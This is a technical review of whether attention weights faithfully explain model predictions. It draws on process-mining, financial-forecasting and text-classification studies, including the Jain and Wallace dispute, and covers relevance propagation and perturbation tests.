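In *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction*, Stevens and De Smedt (2022) tested a closely related model. They adapted the 2020 network that the shared version builds on to predict the outcome of a case. To find out which attributes the network depended on, they replaced the values of one attribute at a time with random other values and measured how much the error rose. They then ranked the attributes by this increase and compared the result with the ranking by attention, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical.

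On a log of building permits from a Dutch municipality, the correlation for attention was 0.40, while a model built from weighted rules reached 0.91 with its own weights. Attention also had a lower correlation than SHAP in 9 of 13 logs. SHAP is a post-hoc method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. Stevens and De Smedt ran it on a model made of decision trees but not on the attention network, so the difference could come from the explanation method, the model, or both.

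They also found that replacing all the activities in the permit log at random changed almost none of the attention network's predictions. This is puzzling because the label depends on which activities occur, and the network predicted it well, with an AUC of 0.90. A network that ignored its inputs could not reach that AUC. The count of changed predictions includes only changes in the predicted class, so the probabilities may have moved considerably without crossing the threshold.

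The most encouraging evidence comes from a different design, a transformer from the process-mining company Celonis, presented in *Universal Multi-Modal Traceformer* (Spaeh, Fang and colleagues, 2026). At every event, a softmax distributes attention over context fields such as the credit score, the employee and the state of the task. The model combines the weighted sum of these fields with the event's activity and time, and a second set of attention layers then processes the sequence of events.

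In one loan case, the model put 95% of its field attention on the credit score and predicted acceptance with a probability of 1.00. When Spaeh and colleagues replaced only the credit score with one from another case, that probability fell to zero and the prediction changed to refusal. They repeated the experiment at 48 points in each of two loan logs, replacing each field in turn.

| Log | Fields | Most-attended field was also the most damaging to replace | Expected by chance | Average fall in probability |
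|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 loan log | 5 | 94% | 20% | 0.79 |
| 2017 loan offers | 12 | 83% | 8.3% | 0.34 |

Replacing a field with moderate attention had no measurable effect. This is good evidence that the largest weight can identify the field that matters. However, Spaeh and colleagues chose points where the model was confident, so a prediction like the one for role_112, at 0.55, would probably not have qualified. The match was also weaker on two building-permit logs, where the context fields helped little.

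Their model also shows how a highlight can leave out something important. The activity name is the field that best predicts the next activity, yet it received less attention than an even split would give it. This is because the model also receives the activity by a direct route that bypasses the field attention. A screen showing only the field weights would suggest that the activity hardly mattered. Spaeh and colleagues also display the attention over past events, but they did not test it by changing those events, so their result does not show that a highlighted event is the right one.

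### Relevance calculated after training

XNAP takes the post-hoc route. Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues (2020), in *XNAP*, trained a bidirectional LSTM without attention to predict the next activity, then used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation to explain its output. The calculation starts from the output for the predicted activity, sets the relevance of all the other outputs to zero, and works backwards to the inputs. Where a unit j adds up weighted values from the layer below, each lower unit i receives a share of its relevance:

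Rᵢ = (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

In this formula, zᵢwᵢⱼ is the amount unit i added to the total zⱼ. The formula leaves out the bias and a small term that prevents division by zero. If two lower units added 3 and −1 to an upper unit's total of 2, and the upper unit has a relevance of 4, the lower units receive relevances of 6 and −2. A unit that feeds several others receives the sum of its shares from them. The resulting relevances are signed and specific to one predicted activity, unlike the products of α and β.

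LSTMs also multiply values by gates, which control how much information passes through. XNAP assigns all the relevance of each product to the value and none to the gate. But the gates also depend on the inputs, so an event receives no relevance for its role in opening or closing a gate. The contributions in an attention model similarly omit an event's effect on the weights of other events.

XNAP reached an accuracy of 84.0% on a log of helpdesk tickets and 75.5% on a sample of purchase orders. Weinzierl and colleagues illustrate its explanations with two cases from each log. "Resolve ticket" has high relevance when the model predicts the end of a case, and "record invoice receipt" has high relevance before "clear invoice". These highlights are sensible, but four examples cannot show how often the method is faithful, and they did not test its faithfulness by altering the events. *Graph Grounded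 Cross Attention Transformer Neural Network* (2026), whose model generates whole sequences of events, also shows the model's attention on representative cases.

XNAP would have missed the role_112 shortcut because its model uses only the activities as input, though Weinzierl and colleagues planned to add other attributes. Builders can use XNAP without designing a special network, and an explanation takes a few seconds. Bassan and colleagues instead trained a process model to explain itself.

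Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, point out that changing one event in a process may affect later ones. This complicates tests that change an event to see whether it mattered, including tests of attention. If a tester deletes "offer sent" but leaves three calls about that offer, the model receives a case that could never occur, and its response may be a poor guide to real cases.

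Yaacov and colleagues use a simulator to generate cases that the process could produce, then look for the smallest sets of event changes that alter the prediction. An event gets a higher score when fewer other events have to change with it. On 22 data sets, their explanations were generally shorter and more stable than those of SHAP and LIME. Short, stable explanations are not necessarily faithful, but using only possible cases would also improve a test of attention.

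Single events may also be too small a unit. If a model depends on there having been calls, removing one of three may change nothing because the other two remain. Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, divide a case into segments where the sequence of activities changes character, such as completing an application and then creating an offer, and calculate one SHAP value for each segment. This also takes less computation, since 20 events have over a million possible combinations and four segments have 16. The clerk learns less from a highlighted segment about which document to open, so a system could show the segment first and the events within it on request.

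### When predictions are chained

A next-activity model can also forecast the rest of a case. The software adds the predicted activity to the prefix and runs the model again until it predicts the end of the case. *Complete Suffix Prediction for Recommendation via Latent Retrieval over Process Graphs* (2026) warns that errors accumulate in models that work step by step. If each prediction were right 79% of the time, independently of the others, three in a row would all be right 49% of the time, and five in a row 31%.

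When predictions are chained, a highlight can also fall on an event that has only been predicted. Suppose the model predicts "filling in information" after pre-acceptance, with a probability of 0.55. That activity becomes the fourth event in the input. If the model then predicts an offer, it may give event four the largest weight, and the clerk sees an offer justified by information that nobody has filled in. The highlight could be faithful, because the model did depend on event four, and still mislead anyone who reads it as a record of what happened.

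Attention over long distances doesn't prevent this. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) says transformers need fewer training epochs than LSTMs because self-attention directly connects all the events in a prefix. Self-attention connects predicted events as easily as recorded ones.

The model of Wickramanayake and colleagues has another difficulty because it predicts only the activity. To add a fourth event, the software must also fill in a performer and an elapsed time. If it copies role_112 from the previous row, the next highlight may fall on a performer that was neither predicted by the model nor recorded in the log for that event.

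The screen should at least mark predicted events differently from recorded ones. When a predicted event is highlighted, the clerk should be able to open it and see its probability and the events highlighted for that prediction. Multiplying the weights along the chain to trace a prediction back to recorded events would be misleading. The software passes on only the most likely activity, so a small change in an early event has no effect through that activity unless it makes a different one most likely. Rerunning the chain with the second most likely activity is more informative, because it shows whether the later steps change. Some models avoid the chain by predicting the remaining steps more directly, but *Complete Suffix Prediction* points out that both approaches usually return a single future when several are plausible.

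### From predicting steps to carrying them out

Next-activity prediction covers only part of what a software robot does. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) defines the task as predicting the label of the next event. Given the label "request payslip", a robot must still determine whom to write to, which months to ask for and which fields to fill in. Agents that operate screens choose such actions themselves. A highlight from an event-log model can help explain why the payslip request came next, but not why the robot sent it to the wrong address.

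Some labels in the log are not actions the bank can take. The customer decides whether to return an offer, so predicting "offer returned" means forecasting the customer's behavior, and the robot can only wait or send a reminder. Before using such a model for automation, a builder has to identify which activities the software may start and which it can only wait for.

The accuracy figures need the same care. In one application from the loan log, approval, registration and activation have identical timestamps, and a fixed script could handle that sequence. Routine steps like these raise the average accuracy, but a learned model is most useful at branches. At the pre-acceptance branch, the model's probability was about 0.55. An accuracy of 0.79 means about one prediction in five is wrong. That accuracy may be acceptable for suggestions to a clerk, but it is too low for software that sends refusals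 unsupervised.

Once a robot carries out the predicted steps, they enter the event log as real events. A later highlight may then point to a payslip request that happened only because the model predicted it, and retraining on the log would train the model to reproduce its own earlier predictions. Role_112 is probably an early example of automated steps appearing in the log. The performer column should therefore record whether each step came from a person, a fixed script or the model, and the highlight should show this beside the event.

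## Highlighting the dates and variables behind a financial forecast

A forecast of stock-market volatility may use a year of daily values for several variables and give a separate prediction for each of the next five days. An analyst therefore has much more to check than a clerk reviewing a loan case with about a dozen events. To help with this, many forecasting networks compute two sets of attention weights, one over the variables and one over the dates.

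### Two stages of attention on stock prices

Qin, Song and colleagues (2017) introduced an early example, the dual-stage attention network, in *A Dual-Stage Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Time Series Prediction*. The network predicts the NASDAQ 100, an index of large American-listed companies, from the share prices of 81 of its members. They collected the prices every minute from July to December 2016, and the network reads ten minutes of prices at a time.

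The first stage weights the stocks. At minute t, the network computes a score for stock k:

eₜᵏ = vᵀ tanh(W[hₜ₋₁; sₜ₋₁] + Uxᵏ)

Here hₜ₋₁ and sₜ₋₁ are the hidden state and memory of an LSTM after the previous minute, xᵏ lists the stock's ten prices, and v, W and U are learned in training. A softmax turns the 81 scores into weights αₜᵏ, and the LSTM takes the weighted prices αₜᵏxₜᵏ as input. The second stage assigns weights to the LSTM's ten hidden states, and another LSTM combines their weighted sum with past values of the index. Unlike a first-stage weight, which applies to one company's price, a second-stage weight therefore applies to a state that also contains information from earlier minutes.

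The network's root mean squared error was 0.31 index points with both attention stages, 0.96 with attention over time alone and 0.39 with attention over the stocks alone, so most of the improvement came from weighting the stocks. However, these errors make the network look better at forecasting than it is, because its inputs include share prices from the same minute as the index value it predicts, and an index is calculated from its members' prices.

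Qin and colleagues also checked the stock weights by adding 81 useless series, made by shuffling the real prices. The network gave the real series larger weights than the shuffled ones, although the error rose from 0.33 to 0.42 at the same network size. Giving real series more weight than shuffled ones is a sensible minimum requirement for a highlight, but it doesn't establish that the top-ranked stock mattered more than the tenth, especially as share prices often move together and a network can use one in place of another.

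### The Temporal Fusion Transformer

The Temporal Fusion Transformer also weights variables and dates separately, but it predicts several future days in one pass. In *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) designed it for three kinds of input: fixed facts about a series, such as the region of a stock index; variables known only up to today, such as returns; and variables known in advance, such as the day of the month. For each future day, it outputs the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as low, middle and high forecasts.

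The network first weights the variables within each day:

vₜ = softmax(GRN(Ξₜ, c))

ξ̃ₜ = Σⱼ vₜ⁽ʲ⁾ ξ̃ₜ⁽ʲ⁾

Ξₜ contains the vectors for all the variables on day t, and c summarises the fixed facts. GRN stands for gated residual network, a small nonlinear network with a gate that can shut off its nonlinear part. Each variable also passes through its own GRN to give ξ̃ₜ⁽ʲ⁾, so the variables stay separate until the network multiplies them by their weights and adds them up. Every GRN ends with layer normalisation, which rescales a vector's entries to a standard spread. This makes the weights easier to compare than those of the dual-stage network, where the size of each price also matters.

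An LSTM then reads the daily vectors in order. It continues into the forecast days, for which it has only the inputs known in advance. Another GRN adds the fixed facts, and an attention layer weights the resulting states.

Lim and colleagues changed this attention layer so that its heads share one set of values. In an ordinary transformer, each head converts the states to values with its own matrix, so equal weights in two heads can multiply quite different numbers. Suppose two heads both give the day of a market panic a weight of 0.8, and the model adds their outputs. If the panic day's value is +1 in one head and −1 in the other, its contributions cancel, but an average of the weights still shows 0.8 beside that day. With a shared value matrix W_V, the output before a final linear layer is

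H̃ = [(1/m) Σₕ Aₕ] V W_V

where m is the number of heads and Aₕ contains the weights of head h. Averaging the heads' outputs now gives the same result as averaging their weights first, so the average on the screen is the one the model uses. The cost is some flexibility, because the heads can attend to different dates but cannot extract different information from the same date.

For a forecast made on day t for τ days ahead, the attention layer computes

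β(t, τ) = Σₙ α(t, n, τ) θ̃(t, n)

where n is the position of a day relative to t, θ̃(t, n) is that day's shared value, and α(t, n, τ) is its weight. This gives the analyst a row of weights for each forecast horizon.

### What the weights showed on volatility data

Realised volatility measures how much a market moved during a day. Lim and colleagues took daily values for 31 stock indices from an existing database, which derives them from prices at five-minute intervals. They trained the network to forecast the next five trading days from the previous 252, about a year. The training data came from before 2016 and the test data from 2018 to June 2019. Two competing recurrent models had losses on the middle forecast 7% and 28% higher than the network's.

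The table gives the variable weights over the test period. The range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Input | Median weight | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Past realised volatility | 0.647 | 0.620 to 0.714 |
| Past daily return | 0.158 | 0.078 to 0.178 |
| Past time index | 0.098 | 0.093 to 0.142 |
| Future day of the month | 0.635 | 0.069 to 0.913 |
| Future day of the week | 0.072 | 0.019 to 0.299 |
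| Future month | 0.055 | 0.008 to 0.713 |

Past volatility is a plausible main input for a volatility forecast. The weight on the day of the month is harder to interpret. Lim and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how markets behave at the turn of the month. However, all the future inputs describe the date, and a softmax divides a total weight of 1 among them even if none affects the forecast much. The region of the index, for example, has a weight of exactly 1 because it is the only fixed input. The range of weights for the day of the month is also so wide that the median describes few individual forecasts.

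The time index counts the days since the start of the training data, so every value in the test period is larger than any used in training. An analyst should check how the forecast responds to these values, even though the time index receives only a tenth of the weight.

Lim and colleagues found no lasting pattern in the network's attention to dates. On average, the network spread its attention evenly across the year, which they compare to a moving average that smooths out noise. An even spread gives each day about 0.4%, so a screen that highlighted the top ten days would show little more than 4% of the attention. When attention is this even, the software should report that no date stands out, because any ten highlighted dates would look like reasons for the forecast.

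The pattern did change in turbulent markets. To measure this, Lim and colleagues compared the weights p for one forecast with the average weights q over the whole period:

κ(p, q) = √(1 − Σⱼ √(pⱼqⱼ))

The distance is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns that do not overlap. For example, if the average attention is 0.25 on each of four days and one forecast puts 0.5 on each of two of them, the sum is about 0.71 and the distance about 0.54. They averaged the distance over the five horizons and treated values above 0.3 as significant. On the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the peaks coincided with periods of high volatility, including the 2008 financial crisis. The network spread its attention evenly over the past in calm periods and concentrated it on sharp changes of trend in volatile ones.

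This is good evidence that the attention responds to market conditions, though it comes from one index and from the training period. But Lim and colleagues did not alter the highlighted days to test whether the forecasts depended on them. A live system could use the distance as a warning that the model is behaving unusually. It would have to compute the average from past forecasts only, because an average over the whole period includes days that have not happened yet.

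### Reading one forecast

Suppose that, eight days after a sharp rise, the network forecasts volatility for the next five trading days. The analyst might see these weights for the first and last days of the forecast.

| Forecast | Day of the sharp rise | Latest day | Other 250 past days | Days within the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day ahead | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 5 days ahead | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

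For tomorrow's forecast, the day of the rise has about fifty times the weight it would have if all days were weighted equally. Its influence on the attention layer may be smaller for the forecast five days ahead. The unhighlighted days still have most of the weight in both rows. The last column is correct because the network can attend to future days whose calendar inputs it already knows.

The analyst can also see the variable weights for the day of the rise, perhaps 0.65 for volatility, 0.16 for the return and 0.19 for the time and calendar inputs. The network computes these weights only from that day's inputs and the fixed facts, so they are the same for all five horizons and later events cannot change them. RETAIN, by contrast, can revise the weights on an old event as later ones arrive.

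Neither set of weights shows whether the rise pushed the forecast up or down. With the same weights, the network might predict high volatility because turbulence tends to persist, or lower volatility because the shock is fading. The low, middle and high forecasts also share one set of weights, so the analyst cannot tell whether a date moved the middle forecast or only widened the range around it. Multiplying a date's weight by a variable's weight would not help, because the LSTM and several nonlinear layers come between them and the output.

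The date labels are also approximate, because the weight on the day of the rise applies to an LSTM state that also contains information from earlier days. A skip connection (a path that lets information bypass a layer) carries the LSTM's output around the attention block, so a past day can affect the forecast even if its attention weight is zero. This route probably matters for volatility forecasts, because Lim and colleagues found the LSTM layer critical on that data when they replaced it with a simpler component.

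To find the direction of the effect, the software can replace the volatility on the day of the rise with a typical value, rerun the model, and show how each of the 15 outputs changes. This takes one extra run for each date the analyst wants to check.

### Attention weights are not impulse responses

Lim and colleagues present the attention weights as a way to study lags, and mention economic models of how long public spending takes to affect national output. An economist could easily mistake a chart of attention by lag for an impulse response, which is the change in a variable over time after a shock of a given size. If a series follows yₜ = −0.5yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, a shock of 1 changes it by 1 at once, then by −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125 in the next three periods. The response has a sign and a size at each horizon, and doubling the shock doubles the response.

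*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains why attention weights cannot replace impulse responses. Economists usually calculate impulse responses from a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each variable from a fixed linear combination of past values of all the variables. The model's coefficients determine the response to a shock. An attention model computes new weights for every window of data, so there is no single response to calculate. A shock to one day's input would change both that day's value and the weights on the other days.

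Another obstacle is that, as Chen and Wang point out, the sampling distribution of a data-dependent weight is unknown. An analyst who sees weights of 0.20 and 0.15 on two dates therefore has no standard way to judge whether the difference would persist after training on a slightly different sample. By contrast, an economist can attach a standard error to a coefficient in a vector autoregression and test whether it differs from zero.

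Rerunning the forecast with a changed input comes closer to an impulse response because it gives a signed change at each horizon, but it still describes only how the model responds in one window. Suppose an analyst raises the interest rate in the input and the inflation forecast falls. In the historical data, central banks often raised rates because inflation was already high, so the model may have learned more from the circumstances of past rises than from their effects. Even a vector autoregression needs extra assumptions to separate the two, such as which variables can respond to each other within the same month. Chen and Wang stress that accurate forecasts do not supply those assumptions.

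### Checking highlighted dates against known answers

In newer forecasting transformers, an attention weight may not correspond to a single date. Chen and Wang describe PatchTST, which groups consecutive observations into patches, and iTransformer, which treats each variable's whole history as one item. A weight in PatchTST can therefore highlight a ten-day patch but not a day within it, while one in iTransformer can highlight interest rates but not a particular month. The designer should decide whether the user needs to see dates or variables before choosing a model.

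CrossScaleNet combines attention over patches with attention over the time steps inside each patch. Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025), in *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention*, tested its highlights on eight artificial data sets where they chose which past values affect the target. In one, only the values from 71 to 77 steps earlier matter, so a model that highlights only recent data would miss them. They report that CrossScaleNet identified the important times better than the other models they compared.

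This is a stronger check than judging whether the weights seem sensible, because there is a right answer. It still tests faithfulness only indirectly, since a model can use different inputs from the ones that generated the data. CrossScaleNet also makes a first forecast without attention and passes it to the final layer, so a date can affect the result without going through attention. Delibasoglu and Heintz include daily exchange rates among their forecasting data, but no one knows the correct lags for these rates. A good score on artificial series therefore gives an analyst some reason to trust the design, but much less reason to trust a particular highlight on a currency forecast.

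### Attention across a person's finances

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Self-Attention Modeling for Financial Vulnerability Prediction*, applied attention across features instead of dates. Their study, led from the University of Edinburgh, classifies people's financial risk rather than forecasting a market. The data came from the bank NatWest and the data provider Smart Data Foundry, and covered 240 weeks between August 2019 and March 2024. Each of the 1,437,900 records covers one person in one week and has 24 features on demographics, income, spending and financial stability.

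The model predicts whether the person received social benefits in that same week, which Xu and colleagues use as a proxy for financial vulnerability. It treats every week as independent, so it cannot track a decline in someone's finances over several months, except through features such as income variability.

Several layers of attention combine the features before a linear layer makes the prediction. To explain the prediction, Xu and colleagues calculate relevance instead of using the attention weights. Their method comes from *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2023), which shares an author with their paper. Li and colleagues object that attention maps do not make clear how an input affects the outcome, and that they leave out other parts of the transformer, including layer normalisation and skip connections.

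The propagation rules come from *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022). They divide an attention head's relevance among its inputs as XNAP does, but with the attention weights in place of the network's fixed weights. Suppose income variability has a value of 3 and an attention weight of 0.4, and age has a value of 1 and a weight of 0.6. These inputs add 1.2 and 0.6 to the head's output. If that output has a relevance of 3, income variability receives 2 and age receives 1, although age has the larger attention weight.

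A simpler method multiplies each input by its gradient, but layer normalisation breaks it. Doubling all the inputs to that layer leaves its output almost unchanged, so the products nearly cancel. Ali and colleagues show that the relevance remaining after the layer is

ΣR(x) = [ε / (ε + Var[x])] ΣR(y)

where R(x) and R(y) are the relevance of the layer's inputs and outputs, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε of 0.00001, almost all the relevance disappears. Their solution is to treat the attention weights and the scaling factor in layer normalisation as constants during the explanation. The relevance scores then sum to the output much more nearly, but they omit a feature's influence on the attention that other features receive. RETAIN's contributions have the same gap.

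Li and colleagues compared this method with raw attention on records from 4,729 intensive-care stays. They removed inputs from least to most relevant and measured how well the model still predicted death. The scores below summarise the model's AUC over the whole removal, so a higher score means the method better identified inputs the model did not need.

| Input | Relevance | Last attention layer | Random order |
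|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly measurements | 0.777 | 0.770 | 0.745 |
| Clinical notes | 0.755 | 0.731 | 0.705 |
| Vital signs from monitors | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.693 |

Relevance did better each time, but only slightly on the hourly measurements. Li and colleagues think the difference was larger for the notes because that network had more layers, and so more computation that attention maps leave out. These results support choosing relevance for a deep network. They cannot show that it works on bank data, and Xu and colleagues report no similar test.

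The Edinburgh model reached an AUC of about 0.90, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.47. This second score averages precision, the share of flagged people who really received benefits, as the model flags more of the people who did. A model with a good overall ranking can therefore still produce many false alarms when few people receive benefits. The inputs also raise some doubt, because Xu and colleagues use benefits as the target but also list them among the features as a type of income. They do not explain how they kept the target out of the input, although an AUC of 0.90 suggests that the model did not simply copy the target from the input.

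When the model correctly flagged someone, the most relevant features were income variability, irregular payment intervals, unemployment and income source. Income variability and payment intervals were also highly relevant in false alarms, so seeing those two features highlighted would do little to help an adviser decide whether a flag was right.

For people whom the model correctly left unflagged, all the average relevance scores were weak. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the model detects signs of risk but does not weigh them against signs of safety. Averaging could also produce weak scores. If a steady salary lowers one person's risk score by 0.5 and an irregular salary raises another's by 0.5, the average relevance of salary is zero even though it affected both predictions.

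The same problem affects their finding that age, sex and postal district contribute little. Age could raise the predicted risk for some people and lower it for others, and the average would hide both effects. A bank that wants to know whether the model treats age groups differently should average the absolute scores, then change the age in individual records and check whether the predictions change.

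## The experiments behind the dispute over attention as explanation

The open dispute over attention as explanation began in 2019, when *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace) concluded that standard attention weights mostly fail to explain predictions. The experiments on both sides used models that process text, such as film reviews and hospital notes. Most of these models were recurrent networks with attention over hidden states, so the weight shown for one word may apply to information from other words.

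Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, they would agree with other measures of importance, and moving the attention to different words would change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace measured each word's importance in two ways. One was the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other, called leave-one-out, was the change in the output after they deleted the word and reran the model.

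They compared these rankings with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the earlier loan case, the three events had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and contributions of 0.12, −0.30 and 0.40. Ranking the events by weight reverses their ranking by size of contribution, so τ is −1.

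The table gives the average τ, or a range when the average differs between the two predicted classes. The averaging model passes each word separately through a small layer before attention, so no information moves between words.

| Task | Gradient, recurrent model | Gradient, averaging model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.34 |
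| Long film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42 to 0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The averaging model's τ of 0.65 corresponds to about 83%.

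Some of the averaging model's advantage follows from how the gradient is calculated. With the attention weights held fixed, a word's gradient in that model contains its own attention weight as a factor, so ranking words by gradient and by attention is bound to give similar results. Leave-one-out is a fairer comparison because the model recomputes its weights after each deletion. On that measure too, the averaging model's τ was about 0.375 higher on average, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the recurrent layer causes much of the mismatch between attention and other measures of word importance.

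One objection is that a long review contains many words that hardly matter, and the noise from ranking them almost at random lowers τ. Jain and Wallace reply that the same noise would affect the gradient and leave-one-out, yet those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. They concede that attention might still agree with the other two measures on the few most important words. This matters for a highlight, which shows only those words.

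Another objection is that agreement between methods is a poor test. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, describes how Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with LIME and several other post-hoc methods. They found that the methods agreed only slightly and concluded that researchers should stop using agreement as a criterion. If the established methods disagree about a prediction, attention cannot match them all. A low τ is therefore a reason to test a highlight further, but it doesn't prove the highlight wrong.

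### Different weights, same prediction

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of the trained model. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They measured this change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. For a model with two classes, this equals the change in the probability of either class.

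In one film review, the attention fell mainly on "waste", and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the attention weights changed this probability by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace also found a set of weights that moved the attention to "was" and left the probability at 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either is misleading.

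They found such alternatives by searching for the weights α̃ most different from the original α that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, α̃) = ½ Σᵢ αᵢ log(αᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ α̃ᵢ log(α̃ᵢ/mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the average of αᵢ and α̃ᵢ. The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence near the maximum.

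The main exception was a model that detects diabetes in hospital notes. When it predicted diabetes, moving the attention usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words strongly indicate the disease, and the model loses its evidence if the attention moves away from them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the comparison with gradients but reject the conclusion drawn from the alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with its other layers. Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without computing them from those parameters, so they did not show that any single model would produce them. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the alternatives might be unlikely under the attention layer itself.

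Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that such a search is easy. A model with two classes and a linear last layer reduces a text to one score. The long film reviews average 179 words, so the score for an average review is a weighted sum of 179 numbers. The new weights only have to sum to one and keep the score the same. These two constraints leave 177 independent ways to change the weights, as long as none falls below zero. Finding alternative weights is therefore unsurprising and does little to explain why the model produced the original ones.

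### Four tests of trained weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. They first retrained each model with equal weights on all the words to see whether it needed attention. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. They excluded that news set and the sports posts from their other tests, because testing a model that doesn't need attention cannot settle whether attention explains predictions. A builder should run this comparison too, because if equal weights work as well as learned ones, showing users the learned weights could suggest a preference that hardly affects the output.

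They then trained eight more models from different random starting values to measure how much the attention weights vary when no one is trying to change them. The weights were surprisingly stable on short film reviews but varied considerably on notes that did not indicate diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are therefore less remarkable than they seem.

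The third test used a network that processes each word separately and combines the words using weights taken from another model. If an LSTM's attention weights pick out informative words, those weights should help this simpler network too.

The last test addresses their own objection to Jain and Wallace. Instead of searching text by text, they trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the ordinary model's predictions while using different weights:

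L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD is the total variation distance between the two models' predictions, and KL measures the difference between two sets of weights. A larger λ pushes the adversary's weights further from the ordinary ones. The table gives F1 scores for λ = 0.001 and includes results from using the ordinary and adversarial weights in the word-by-word network.

| Data set | Ordinary LSTM | Adversary | Divergence of weights | Word network, ordinary weights | Word network, adversary's weights | Word network, equal weights |
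|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.65 | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.404 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.58 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.873 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.62 | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.812 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.62 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.863 |

The results give both sides some support. On the long film reviews, the adversary was as accurate as the ordinary model even though its attention weights diverged from that model's by nearly the maximum of 0.69. This confirms, without the flaw in the original experiment, that models with very different weights can predict equally well. On the diabetes notes, however, a similar divergence lowered F1 by more than eight points.

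Compared with equal weights, the adversary's weights made the word network perform worse on both sets of film reviews, while the ordinary weights made it perform better. Ordinary training therefore gives the weights information about which words matter for the task. But this is not quite evidence that the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words. The adversary is also an LSTM and can carry information from one word into the state of another, so its weights might suit its own states and still be useless to a network that processes each word separately.

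### How many items must go before the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding test to attention. They asked only whether a large weight identifies an important input to the attention layer, even if that input is a hidden state that combines information from several words. Their models classified questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible classes. Some models applied their final attention layer to sentences and others to words.

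They set selected weights to zero and divided the remaining weights by their sum, so the weights again added up to one. Without the division, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training, so the model's response might be unrepresentative. The loan example used the same calculation to remove the registration event while keeping the other events' effects fixed.

Removing the sentence with the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When the random sentence had the larger effect, the two weights tended to be nearly equal. These results favour attention as an explanation, but removing the top sentence changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the data set, even though most documents had ten or fewer sentences.

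Serrano and Smith suggest that documents often repeat evidence, much as a loan case may contain several calls about one offer. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which may be enough to identify the topic. Removing some of the repeated evidence may then change nothing if the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one. For example, if a file contains only three missed payments, each with the same effect u, the weighted sum is u whether all three remain or only one.

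Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. They ranked the items in four ways: by attention, at random, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. A better ranking changes the predicted class after fewer removals.

Removing items in order of attention generally changed the decision with fewer removals than random order, but often with more than the gradient ranking. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder (a layer that mixes in information from neighbouring words or sentences), the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for over half of the test documents. In the models with recurrent layers and attention over words, changing the decision often required removing a large share of all the words, so a highlight of five words would have left out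 most of what supported the decision.

When only one item was removed, however, removing the gradient's top item changed the decision less often than removing attention's top item in 14 of 24 models. Removing the item with the highest product of weight and gradient changed the decision more often than removing attention's top item in all 24. In these models the last layer before the softmax is linear, so the product equals the item's contribution to the winning class minus its average contribution across classes, apart from a scaling factor that all the items share. These experiments support multiplying each weight by its effect before choosing a highlight, and comparing contributions across the possible outcomes.

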